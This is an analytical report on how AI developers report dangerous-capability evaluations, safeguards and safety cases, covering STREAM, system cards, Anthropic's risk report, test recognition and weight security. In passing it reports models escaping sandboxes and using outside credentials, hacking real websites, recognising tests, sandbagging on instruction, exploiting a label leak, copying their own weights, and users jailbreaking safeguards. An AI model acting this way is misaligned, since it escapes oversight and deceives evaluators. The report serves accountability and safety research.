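| | Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks and treatment of ambiguous questions |
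| | Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number and recruitment |
| | Human grading | Instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| | Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic measuring it |
| | AI grader | Which model | Any modifications to it |
| | AI grading | Instructions and basis for marks | An example prompt, and how the company combined repeated gradings |
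| | AI grader's accuracy | Whether the company compared it with experts or another AI grader | Level of agreement, or the reason for not checking |
| Elicitation | Version | Versions tested, and whether any matched the released model | If none did, the estimated difference in ability |
| | Safeguards | Those active in the test, and any attempts to get round them | How thorough the attempts were, or why there were none |
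| | Methods | Prompts, tools, attempts and further training | Detailed settings, including limits on time or length |
| Performance | Score | A suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum | Clearly labelled figures and the reason for choosing that summary |
| | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |
| | Other conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Figures for each condition, or the reason for not testing |
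| Baseline | People | Number and qualifications | Recruitment and likely bias |
| | Human scores | A summary comparable with the model's | Uncertainty, and differences between the two tests |
| | Human conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and time actually spent |
| | No human baseline | The reason | Supporting details, such as the likely cost |
| | Substitute | Another comparison, such as a stronger model or expert opinion | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |
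| Interpretation | Conclusion | The judgement on ability and risk, and its effect on the company's decisions | How much each test and other evidence contributed |
| | Falsification | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the company registered them in advance |
| | Forecast | Likely improvement over the next three to six months | Reasons, and when a model in the family may reach the next threshold |
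| | Time | How long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure |
| | Disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disputes arose | A brief account of them |

A test normally has to meet at most 23 of these criteria, because some apply only to human graders or only to AI graders, and others apply only to tests with a human baseline or only to tests without one.

Some of the less obvious criteria respond to problems that have already occurred. McCaslin and colleagues ask about safeguards partly because removing them can lower a model's score as well as raise it. In two tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, possibly because the extra training that produced the latter had damaged its abilities. They also ask for a forecast, because users often find better ways to elicit a model's abilities after its release. They ask how much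 time staff had to consider the results because companies have sometimes allowed only hours or days between the tests and the launch.

The standard is long, but a few sentences satisfy many of its criteria. It requires only one published example, whereas the EU Code requires at least five random samples in the report to the AI Office. Companies can keep hazardous details private if they give them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

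STREAM's main limit is that it measures only how well a test is reported, so a company could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because experts need a good description to recognise a poor test, but they warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also excludes red teaming and trials that compare people working with and without AI, though both often give better evidence of real danger than a written test.

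### How three company reports compared with it

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three dated from April to June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it.

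For most tests, two authors graded the report independently, then all three discussed each judgement and voted where they could not agree. Only one author made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The team sent its findings to the companies and considered their objections before finalising the grades. All three authors had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably grade some items differently.

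Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully, and missed the other seven. This count includes any criterion that any report met for any test, so each individual test met fewer. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one laboratory test, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. No company published an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete set of results that would have changed its conclusion.

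Because of the omissions, readers of Google's results could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favored the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

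The o3 report had a subtler problem, in that the format of one test hid an improvement over o1, the model's predecessor. OpenAI used a virology test from the non-profit SecureBio in a format with one correct choice per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them in its preferred, harder format, in which the model has to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI did not breach good practice, but the example shows why reports should state the format next to the score.

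Companies could easily fill many of the gaps in their reports. For example, they can copy the number of questions and the expert scores from the paper that introduced a test. Full elicitation details are harder to publish because they may help attackers or competitors.

### Who ran the test, and whether anyone can compare it

STREAM includes little about the people who carried out the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a report also cover who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. On each point, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also explain what would make the results out of date, such as substantial further training.

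These details change how much weight a result deserves. If an outside group finds nothing dangerous after two days with a model whose safeguards are on, that is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after a month with a version without safeguards. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside bodies, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Twelve of the 20 gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, and three gave some about their background. Scores varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

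Results for the same model are scattered across company reports, academic papers and public rankings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that collects these results and traces each score to a particular test, subset and scoring rule. (The project is separate from the 2025 *EvalCards* proposal.) The tool also flags missing settings, distinguishes developers' own results from other people's, and shows where scores for the same test disagree. It draws mostly on information that is already public, whereas audit cards and STREAM depend on someone filling in a form.

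The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A developer's score can therefore depend a good deal on who ran the test, and usually nobody else has published a score to compare it with. Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks, so Reuel and colleagues measured reporting habits across the field rather than the quality of frontier safety reports.

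Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 examined claims instead of settings. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. In the documents, 38.1% of the claims had good support (confidence interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% had none. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

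The sample limits how far these numbers apply to mandatory reports. Mahule took the claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where companies, academics and hobbyists share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Few Hugging Face model cards resemble the long system cards of the largest developers.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined documents closer to those the new laws cover. It assessed 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of the claims using the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to the material needed to repeat it. With only 61 claims, the true share could plausibly be from about 11% to 31%, but even 31% is low.

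### Whether the results support the conclusions

A report can describe its tests in detail and still fail to justify its conclusions. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic of AI companies' safety practices, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. He argued that the companies presented test results as evidence that their models were not too dangerous but mostly did not explain why the results supported that conclusion, even though many of the scores looked alarming.

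His clearest example was o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, implying that they could not yet do so. Yet OpenAI described one of its four biology tests as nearly saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or beat the expert baseline. OpenAI did not explain what result would have led it to conclude that o3 could give novices this help.

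Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help with the key stages of making a weapon, citing six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller companion of Opus 4, did not need its ASL-3 safeguards. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly left unclear what they meant and which ones determined its judgment. It also stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not rule out both being dangerous.

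Stein-Perlman found the same pattern in cybersecurity. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of them. He was less critical of Google on cybersecurity because its model's scores were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, although Google had not published its thresholds.

He also argued that companies were underestimating their models' abilities because their elicitation was weak. In Anthropic's tests on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, one version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 and its successor scored 0.24. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had already obtained 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only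 test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. That increase is far larger than the one from 62% to 74% in the invented example.

One person who responded to the critique defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds by arguing that the tests of the time did not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could do very well on them and still be of little use to a real attacker. This is a reasonable argument, but it is also the kind Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to publish. Another asked who decides what a good test is. STREAM, which appeared two months later, partly answers this by setting criteria for how a test is described and leaving expert readers to judge whether the test is good. Reed and colleagues add that companies may have good reasons to weigh all their evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They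 still recommend that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk. The company could revise that set later.

Stein-Perlman himself doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions, but OpenAI soon changed how it handled uncertain results. The *ChatGPT agent* system card, published in July 2025, reports that OpenAI applied its "High" biological safeguards although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had left o3 below the threshold when in doubt, but now it took doubt as a reason to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. A precautionary conclusion needs less support from the tests, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

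### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) answers much of the 2025 criticism on biology. The company identifies the threat as a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical weapon, and says it considers practical laboratory skill one of the main obstacles. It reports four tests of that skill, each with the number of questions, an expert baseline and an "indicative threshold".

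| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Whether Astra crosses the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Its raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, below the threshold of 48. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct adds 16, for a total of 54. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, which ran its own virology test on an earlier version of Astra, excluded refused questions and reported 57.8%. If each had published a percentage without its scoring rule, readers might have mistaken the gap for a difference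 in ability.

OpenAI concluded from three results above the threshold that it should treat Astra as "High", and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Readers can follow that reasoning and dispute it. The company also disclosed a flaw in a test that it is retiring. The model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were, but some interim versions inferred from a label containing "single_true" that there was only one.

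Elicitation remains the weak point. OpenAI says in general terms that it tried various methods, including prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and that the scores are a lower bound. For some newer tests it also lists the tools and data the model received, but for the four in the table, an outsider can't judge how close the scores come to the model's limit. A model could also score low deliberately. Astra's accuracy on one test fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to underperform.

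OpenAI ran four tests for the more serious "Critical" level, at which a model could help experts create new threats, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the thresholds. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to revise them, but does not state whether it fixed them before testing Astra. Revision is reasonable for new tests, but readers of the next report will need to check whether a threshold has risen along with the scores.

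Stein-Perlman's criticism still applies to the section on AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 out of 41, on a test made from real faults in OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI describes this as below its "High" threshold but gives no number for the threshold in the text. With so few problems, the confidence interval around the score runs from about 65% to 91%. The test therefore couldn't show that the model is below a threshold of 80%, but it would be much stronger evidence that the model is below one of 95%.

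Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, clearly defines its biological thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card also sorts its automated biology tests by the threshold they bear on, a link the 2025 critique had found hard to work out.

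Anthropic also promises to identify the configuration it used in each test, but its descriptions of Mythos 5.1 are not quite consistent. In the summary, it says the model has more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, but in the account of its methods, it says the model has none. Safeguards may cause a test to understate what a model can do, so readers need to know which description applies to each result.

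The most revealing case is a test of whether the model could run a campaign to manipulate people online. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result it could have left out. But simulated targets would have been an equal weakness if the model had scored low. Readers can tell whether the company treats good and bad results alike only if it states, before running the test, what it would conclude from each.

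## How a report should justify the decision to release

A developer can run its tests well and report them in full without showing that releasing the model is acceptable. Suppose two models get the same high score on a test of laboratory skill. One is available only through its developer's website, where filters block questions about dangerous pathogens. The other is much riskier to release because anyone can download its weights and run it without filters.

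To turn a score into an estimate of risk, the developer also has to judge how many people would try to cause harm, how much the model would help them, what other obstacles they would face and how bad the result would be. It has little data on any of these. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain". Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is worth taking for the model's benefits, so the developer has to argue for its decision.

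### Four arguments for release

Developers mostly rely on four arguments, often in combination.

| Argument | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous ability | The harm requires an ability that the tests measure; the testers drew out nearly all of that ability; the model fell short; users won't make up the difference after release | Hard and relevant tests, strong elicitation, a forecast of improvement |
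| The safeguards are strong enough | People can reach the model only through channels the developer controls; the safeguards stop enough skilled attackers; they keep working; the developer notices if they don't | Attacks by skilled testers, records of use, security reviews |
| The model does not tend to misbehave | The tests resemble real use; the model acts the same way in both; a bad tendency would show up in the tests; training did not merely teach the model to pass them | Varied and realistic tests, records of real use, details of training |
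| The release adds little to existing risk | A comparable model is already available; the new one is no more dangerous in any way that matters; one more supplier makes little difference; the existing risk is tolerable | Side-by-side tests of abilities and safeguards |

The simplest argument for release is that the model can't do something dangerous, because then no safeguard has to work. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August it was even less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If every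 strong model passes a test, the test can't show that any of them lacks the ability.

Developers then have to rely more on safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 although the model met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and its "High" thresholds for biological weapons and AI self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the company as saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But safeguards have to improve as models do. Stopping 99 attempts in 100 may be enough when a successful attacker can do little damage, but not when one success could kill thousands.

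Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the earlier rating had relied on.

The argument from good conduct mainly concerns harm that the model itself initiates. It gives less reassurance about users who trick a well-behaved model into helping them cause harm. Its weakest premise is that the model acts the same way in tests as in real use. This premise becomes harder to defend as models get better at recognising tests.

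A company can argue that its release adds little risk only if someone else already offers a comparable model, so the company with the most dangerous model can't use this argument. The argument can also let risk build up gradually. If each of ten successive releases is 5% riskier than the one before, every company can call its own addition small, but the last model is about 63% riskier than the starting point. The EU Code of Practice limits this buildup by requiring a company that relies on such a comparison to show that its new model is similarly safe or safer, and to justify treating the older model as a safe reference.

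### What a safety case adds to a list of results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and explains how the evidence supports each one.

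The developer with the biology test could publish a list of results: the model scored 62%, its filters blocked 98% of harmful requests, and one outside laboratory took part. To write a safety case, it would first have to state a claim, such as "Offering this model on our website will not significantly help an untrained person make a biological weapon." It might then argue that the model still fails at the steps novices find hardest, that the filters catch most requests for help with the other steps, and that staff would close a persistent attacker's account before a project lasting months could succeed. A reader can now see two problems that the list did not expose: the developer has offered no evidence about closing accounts, and it has not said whether the 98% was measured against skilled attackers or simple requests.

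Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers often use the term "safety case" without following the method. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is followed by evidence, with no explanation of how the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues also object that many developers start building the case only when the model is finished, and conclude that it is safe because they found no problems. Aerospace engineers base their argument for safety on decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests. An AI developer might similarly explain how it changed training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or why it accepted a design that made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

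Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely approve a decision already made. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort people's judgement, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply is sound in principle, but Greenblatt's worry is reasonable when a company has already chosen a launch date. Readers should be suspicious of a safety case that contains no evidence against release.

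A serious attempt also takes time. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, someone who helped write Anthropic's 2025 pilot report says it took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. The analysis found that arguments from ability, conduct and control were each inadequate for the models of the time. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, so a six-month study of the first model would have appeared after its successor.

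Once an argument is written down, though, outsiders can examine it without much help from the company. Reviewers who had limited contact with Google DeepMind examined its case that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims. They used an established method from safety engineering and found important concerns.

### The margin, the expiry conditions and the decision

Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires a report to include the safety margin, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of the decision, so a list of results would not be enough.

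Samwald and colleagues say the margin must allow for the model improving after the assessment, for weak elicitation and for safeguards that people circumvent or disable. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. In the biology example, the model first scored eight points below the threshold, but better elicitation raised its score by twelve. A company that knew such gains were possible could not reasonably call eight points a sufficient margin.

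Under the Code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a model reaches the highest tier, the company must then add another, but it can still release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must add protections and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

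The expiry conditions make the justification easier to test later. In the biology example, they might include giving the model access to specialised laboratory software, or a new study showing that novices gain more from such models than experts had assumed. If one of these happens, the company must update its Model Report. If the company changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

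The company has to say in the report whether governments, outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced its decision to release the model. The Code's rules on responsibility recommend that a board committee oversee risk, and that the executive who monitors risk not also be in charge of building the products. It would be useful for officials to ask whether that executive agreed with the release.

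### Reconstructing Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework has provided for periodic risk reports that cover its models together, in addition to each model's system card. The first report covered only a few especially important kinds of catastrophe. The second, from August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It addresses automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims or reasoning that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable.

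The argument about misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic's concern is that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with its decisions, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The main models it considers are Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that it uses internally and has no plans to release. It divides misalignment that nobody planted into kinds it has already seen, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it calculates:

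*expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that precautions fail to prevent*

By definition, the three results add up to the risk that such misalignment leads to disaster by one of eight listed routes, so the conclusion depends on how large the numbers are. Anthropic supports its estimates with the first six claims below and uses the last two to argue that other routes and planted misalignment add little risk.

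| Claim | Main grounds | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to be good at hiding misconduct | Poor results on tests of concealment | Some tests on released models, none on Model 2 |
| 2. Known misconduct would do little catastrophic harm | The models seemed to be trying to finish their tasks | Published incidents, but not the full records |
| 3. Severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests | The conduct of released models, but little about training |
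| 4. Misalignment confined to particular situations would do little expected harm | Experience, and the difficulty of succeeding at a complex plan | Very little |
| 5. Anthropic would probably catch and limit harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Monitoring of internal use, and the likelihood of repeated attempts | Known failures, but not the coverage of monitoring |
| 6. It would be somewhat likely to limit harm from widespread hidden misalignment | Mainly claim 1 and existing precautions | Very little |
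| 7. Eight listed routes to disaster cover the danger well enough | Anthropic's own analysis | The list itself |
| 8. The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | Difficulty, and lack of motive | The reasoning, but not internal security |

By this reasoning, the risk from the three kinds of unplanned misalignment would be very low. Anthropic was uncertain, so it rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

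Claim 7 is the easiest to dispute, because anyone can check the list for omissions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), argues that the list concentrates on intentional harm and neglects damage that a model does incidentally while pursuing another goal. He cites the failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. He also objects that preparing for eight known dangers shows little about how the company would handle one it hadn't thought of.

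Claim 5 is harder to check, because only Anthropic knows how much of its models' activity it monitors and how often it misses something. The public evidence weakens the assumption that someone would see the warning signs in time. Mowshowitz points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. This does not show, however, that Anthropic would miss a sustained attempt to cause a catastrophe.

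Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, so a reader can't treat the eight claims as independent protections. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and precautions would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the full catastrophe. If the model is good at hiding misconduct, both figures might be much higher, say 10% and 80%, which gives 8%. Even a 10% chance that the model has this ability raises the overall estimate to about 0.9%, nine times the original.

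Part of the evidence for claim 1 comes from the models' written reasoning. Anthropic discloses that it exposed this reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that graders reward. Outsiders would need details of the training to judge how much this matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have requested an external review of the document but had not. Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating despite rejecting several of the arguments for it, and he credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld.

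### When a model may recognise the test

Much of the evidence for claim 3 comes from alignment assessments, which test how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to deceive people, exceed its permissions or undermine safety work. If a model can recognise these tests, a good result is much weaker evidence.

Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A model without the tendency always passes a particular test, and a model with it fails 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to about 0.5%. But if a model with the tendency would pass 80% of the time because it can recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4%. Running the test a thousand times may not help, because the model could recognise it every time.

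Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when prompted to. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

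Anthropic made the problem explicit in an earlier document, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report makes one claim about what the alignment assessment found and a separate claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. The second claim rests partly on the model's unreliability on complex tasks. The argument that the model behaves well therefore depends partly on the model lacking an ability, and that support will weaken as models become more reliable.

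The writer nostalgebraist raised a similar objection to the Claude Opus 4 system card in 2025. He doubted that the model was dangerous, but asked whether a company that had mistakenly released a deceptive model would have published much the same document. Someone who helped write the alignment assessment replied that it was not meant to reassure people, and that feeling nervous after reading it was reasonable. That is a fair defence of the assessment as a record of what the testers saw, but it also means that a developer cannot justify a release with the assessment alone.

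If a developer runs the same tests on many versions of a model and adjusts the training until the model passes most of them, the final result may partly reflect training towards the tests. Anthropic argued in August that this was unlikely to have distorted its assessment much. Mowshowitz was less sure, and so was Claude, whose own review of the document Anthropic included.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore rank two models correctly but give the wrong rate of misconduct for both. To argue that a model behaves well enough to release, a developer also needs records of real use,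 and before release these can come only from limited trials or from its own staff.

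## What reports say about safeguards and security, and what they may leave out

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but filters called classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers, which are separate software. The weights would still carry the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief could undo it with further training.

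A report therefore has to cover two kinds of protection. Safeguards against misuse limit what people can do with a model through the developer's service, while security measures stop people from stealing its weights. Readers need the same five pieces of information about each.

| | Safeguards against misuse | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | A novice with one account, or a skilled team with many | Criminals, a foreign state, an employee or the model itself |
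| Measures | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans, vetting of users | Encryption, limits on staff access, alerts for unusual copying |
| Tests | Who attacked, for how long, and what they knew about the safeguards | Simulated break-ins and outside security reviews |
| Results | Share of attacks that worked, and how much help the attackers got | Whether the testers reached the weights, and how soon staff noticed |
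| Remaining weakness | Kinds of attack that still work, and harmless requests blocked | Attackers the company does not expect to stop |

### Safeguards in three Anthropic releases

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in less than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests). According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers passed the tasks to Opus 4.8. This result shows that the classifiers recognise openly worded cybersecurity tasks, but it doesn't show that they would catch a skilled attacker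 who disguised one.

The 1,000 hours of testing are more relevant to skilled attackers, but finding nothing in that time is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every hour had the same chance of success, the result would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as one every 330 hours or so. At that rate, attackers who together spent 10,000 hours could expect about 30 successes. Readers also need to know how skilled the testers were.

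Britain's AISI measures how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, although AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. If companies reported this time and described the testers, readers could compare one model with the next.

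Anthropic's own results are hard to compare in this way. In the September card for Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, whereas in June it had referred to a universal jailbreak. Readers can't tell whether the safeguards became stronger without knowing how the company defines both terms. Anthropic is clearer in the September card about what the safeguards allow, stating that Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities when any user asks. It also acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless requests, because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

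In November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and described the safeguards as equally robust (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). The drop in blocks can't support that claim. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 4,000 requests, 20 of them from real attackers. New classifiers that block 1,800 might stop all 20 attackers or only five, with almost no difference in the total. To show that the safeguards were equally robust, a company would have to publish the share of skilled attacks that each version stopped.

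A report should still include the number of harmless requests blocked, because it shows how much the protection burdens ordinary users. Mowshowitz defended the broad blocking in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative was to keep everyone on the older model, not to offer the new one with fewer restrictions.

### Security of the weights

None of these figures is about theft, and American law gives companies little reason to discuss theft when they release a model. California requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights. But none of the four summaries in the transparency report is specifically about security, so it would come up only under the "other steps" the company took to follow its framework. Readers may get only a general description that the company reviews once a year, and may not learn whether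 it strengthened its security for a much more dangerous model.

Signatories to the EU Code must be more specific, although they are writing for officials. They must set a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outside groups. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The goal must also cover insider threats, which the Code defines to include an AI model that copies out its own weights.

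The Code then lists protective measures, such as keeping a register of every device that holds the weights and setting an alert for anyone copying them to a device the company does not manage. Companies should also run background checks on staff who might gain access, and confirm at least every six months which people and programs need access. A company can use a different measure if it explains in the Model Report how that measure meets the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

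A group with €1 million is a modest opponent for a company protecting the most capable models. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A foreign intelligence service would fit that description, and it could spend far more than €1 million on stealing the weights. The Code requires companies to consider other expected attackers too. A company that does not think it could stop a state should say so in its report.

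Anthropic has published results relevant to the model as an insider threat. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2's output also included suspicions of being tested more often than earlier Claude models' output did, which makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real use.

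Companies can report how well they protect a model's weights from outside thieves while revealing little that would help them. For example, a developer might write that a hired team spent six weeks trying to reach the weights and took over two employees' accounts, but that security staff caught the team on the ninth day, before it found a copy of the weights. Readers would learn far more from this than from a claim of "industry-leading security".

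Reports should also state when protections began. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so readers need to know whether its protections were in place during development as well as at release.

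### Why companies hold details back

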